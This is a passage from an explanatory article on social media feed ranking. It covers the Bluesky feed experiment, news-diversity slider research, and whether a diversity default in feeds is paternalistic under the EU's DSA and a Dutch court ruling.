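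X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional media, and people who used it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after switching the algorithm off, so the activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. The accounts a user follows depend partly on what earlier rankings showed them. Dutch users who switch feeds may likewise keep seeing accounts they followed because of Meta's past rankings, although X under Elon Musk and Meta's services may rank politics very differently.

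This is another reason to run the tests on new users that Nyhan and colleagues called for, because a feed's ranking may influence people more before it has shaped whom they follow.

### Limiting the loudest users on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for it, so researchers did not have to rely on a company's algorithm. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment led by William Brady and published in *Nature* in 2026. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do, and another was chronological.

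The third feed, which the team called "diversified extremity", ranked people who post extremely often lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. It did not balance outlets, parties or viewpoints. If a few angry accounts write most of the posts about an issue, this method shows more posts from calmer people, but those people may all hold the same opinion.

Before the election, the engagement-based feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after the election it contained nearly 80 percent more. If 10 in every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, about 14 in every 100 would do so in the engagement-based feed before the election and about 18 after.

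In 2020, by contrast, Facebook and Instagram users saw more political content in chronological feeds. The two results are compatible because the effect of chronological order depends on the ranking it replaces. It increases political content if the previous algorithm promoted family photographs and reduces it if that algorithm promoted quarrels.

People with the engagement-based feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. People with the diversified feed saw less toxicity and outrage than those with the engagement-based feed, and judged these norms more accurately. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more.

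These advantages are relative to the engagement-based feed. The university says the chronological feed also provided a positive experience and less contentious content, so a platform might get much of the benefit by sorting posts by time. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the feeds did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

### Giving readers the controls

The Dutch order lets people choose between two feeds. A finer control would let them choose what kind of news they get. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested sliders for this on 102 Americans between September and December 2021.

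Participants rated 30 political articles, one at a time. Half could only vote each article up or down. The others could also see the system's estimates of which topics and political positions they wanted, and adjust both for 11 subjects such as taxes and abortion. They could, for example, ask for more conservative articles on taxes and more centrist ones on abortion.

Liu and colleagues scored each article from −2 (extremely liberal) to +2 (extremely conservative). A list's extremeness is the average distance of its articles' scores from zero. Its diversity is the Shannon entropy of its distribution over the five positions, divided by the highest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1. A list spread evenly over the positions has a diversity of 1 and an extremeness of 1.2. If a reader moves the sliders until half the articles are centrist and half mildly liberal, extremeness falls to 0.5,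 but diversity also falls, to 0.43, because the list now covers only two of the five positions.

In the study, among people whose lists began at medium or high extremeness, those with sliders moved toward the center more than those without. People who began with the mildest lists moved slightly the other way. Diversity fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. The fall in diversity is the firmer finding, because the differences between the groups in extremeness are not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

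The sliders did make people better informed. People without sliders thought they had seen diverse news, but far fewer thought so after the researchers showed them a chart of its political positions. However, people with sliders said they enjoyed the system less. The sliders also appeared automatically after every five articles, so they were hard to ignore. On an ordinary news site, many readers would never open them.

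### Is a diversity default paternalistic?

The case for user control is that people should decide for themselves what they read. The Dutch courts took this view of the DSA. User control also spares designers from deciding which outlets or opinions deserve more space. But it mainly helps those who use it, as with Pinterest's skin-tone filter, and people may use it to narrow their feeds.

A diversity default reaches everyone else. Critics can call it paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good, as when a designer gives a debate about pensions to a reader who wants football. The objection is stronger when users do not notice the added variety, as in the Swiss news app, because they cannot refuse it.

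The usual reply is that a feed must put something first, so rejecting the diversity default would leave the reader with another default. A company that ranks by predicted engagement also decides what people will see, and does so for its own benefit. Even chronological order favors whoever posts most.

This reply shows that the existing feed is not neutral, but it does not show that designers may choose any ranking they like. Some defaults are easier for users to understand and leave than others. Anyone can check whether a feed is chronological, but to check whether it is politically balanced, they would need to know who rated the outlets and where the raters drew the center.

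Some arguments for variety are not paternalistic. If a citizen's vote affects other people, those people have an interest in whether the citizen has heard the other side, much as they do in whether a driver has learned the rules of the road. But this argument depends on evidence that varied feeds benefit others, and the experiments on attitudes have found small effects at best.

A platform could also combine user control with designed variety by starting everyone on a varied feed, explaining how it chooses the items, and keeping a switch to other feeds on the same screen. DLA Piper considers nudging lawful under the DSA as long as it does not materially distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions. If the platform used profiling to tailor the variety to each person, Article 38 would require it to offer an alternative without profiling. Under the Dutch ruling, people who left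 the varied feed would have the same protection as those who leave Meta's current one, so the platform could not switch them back the next time they opened the app.
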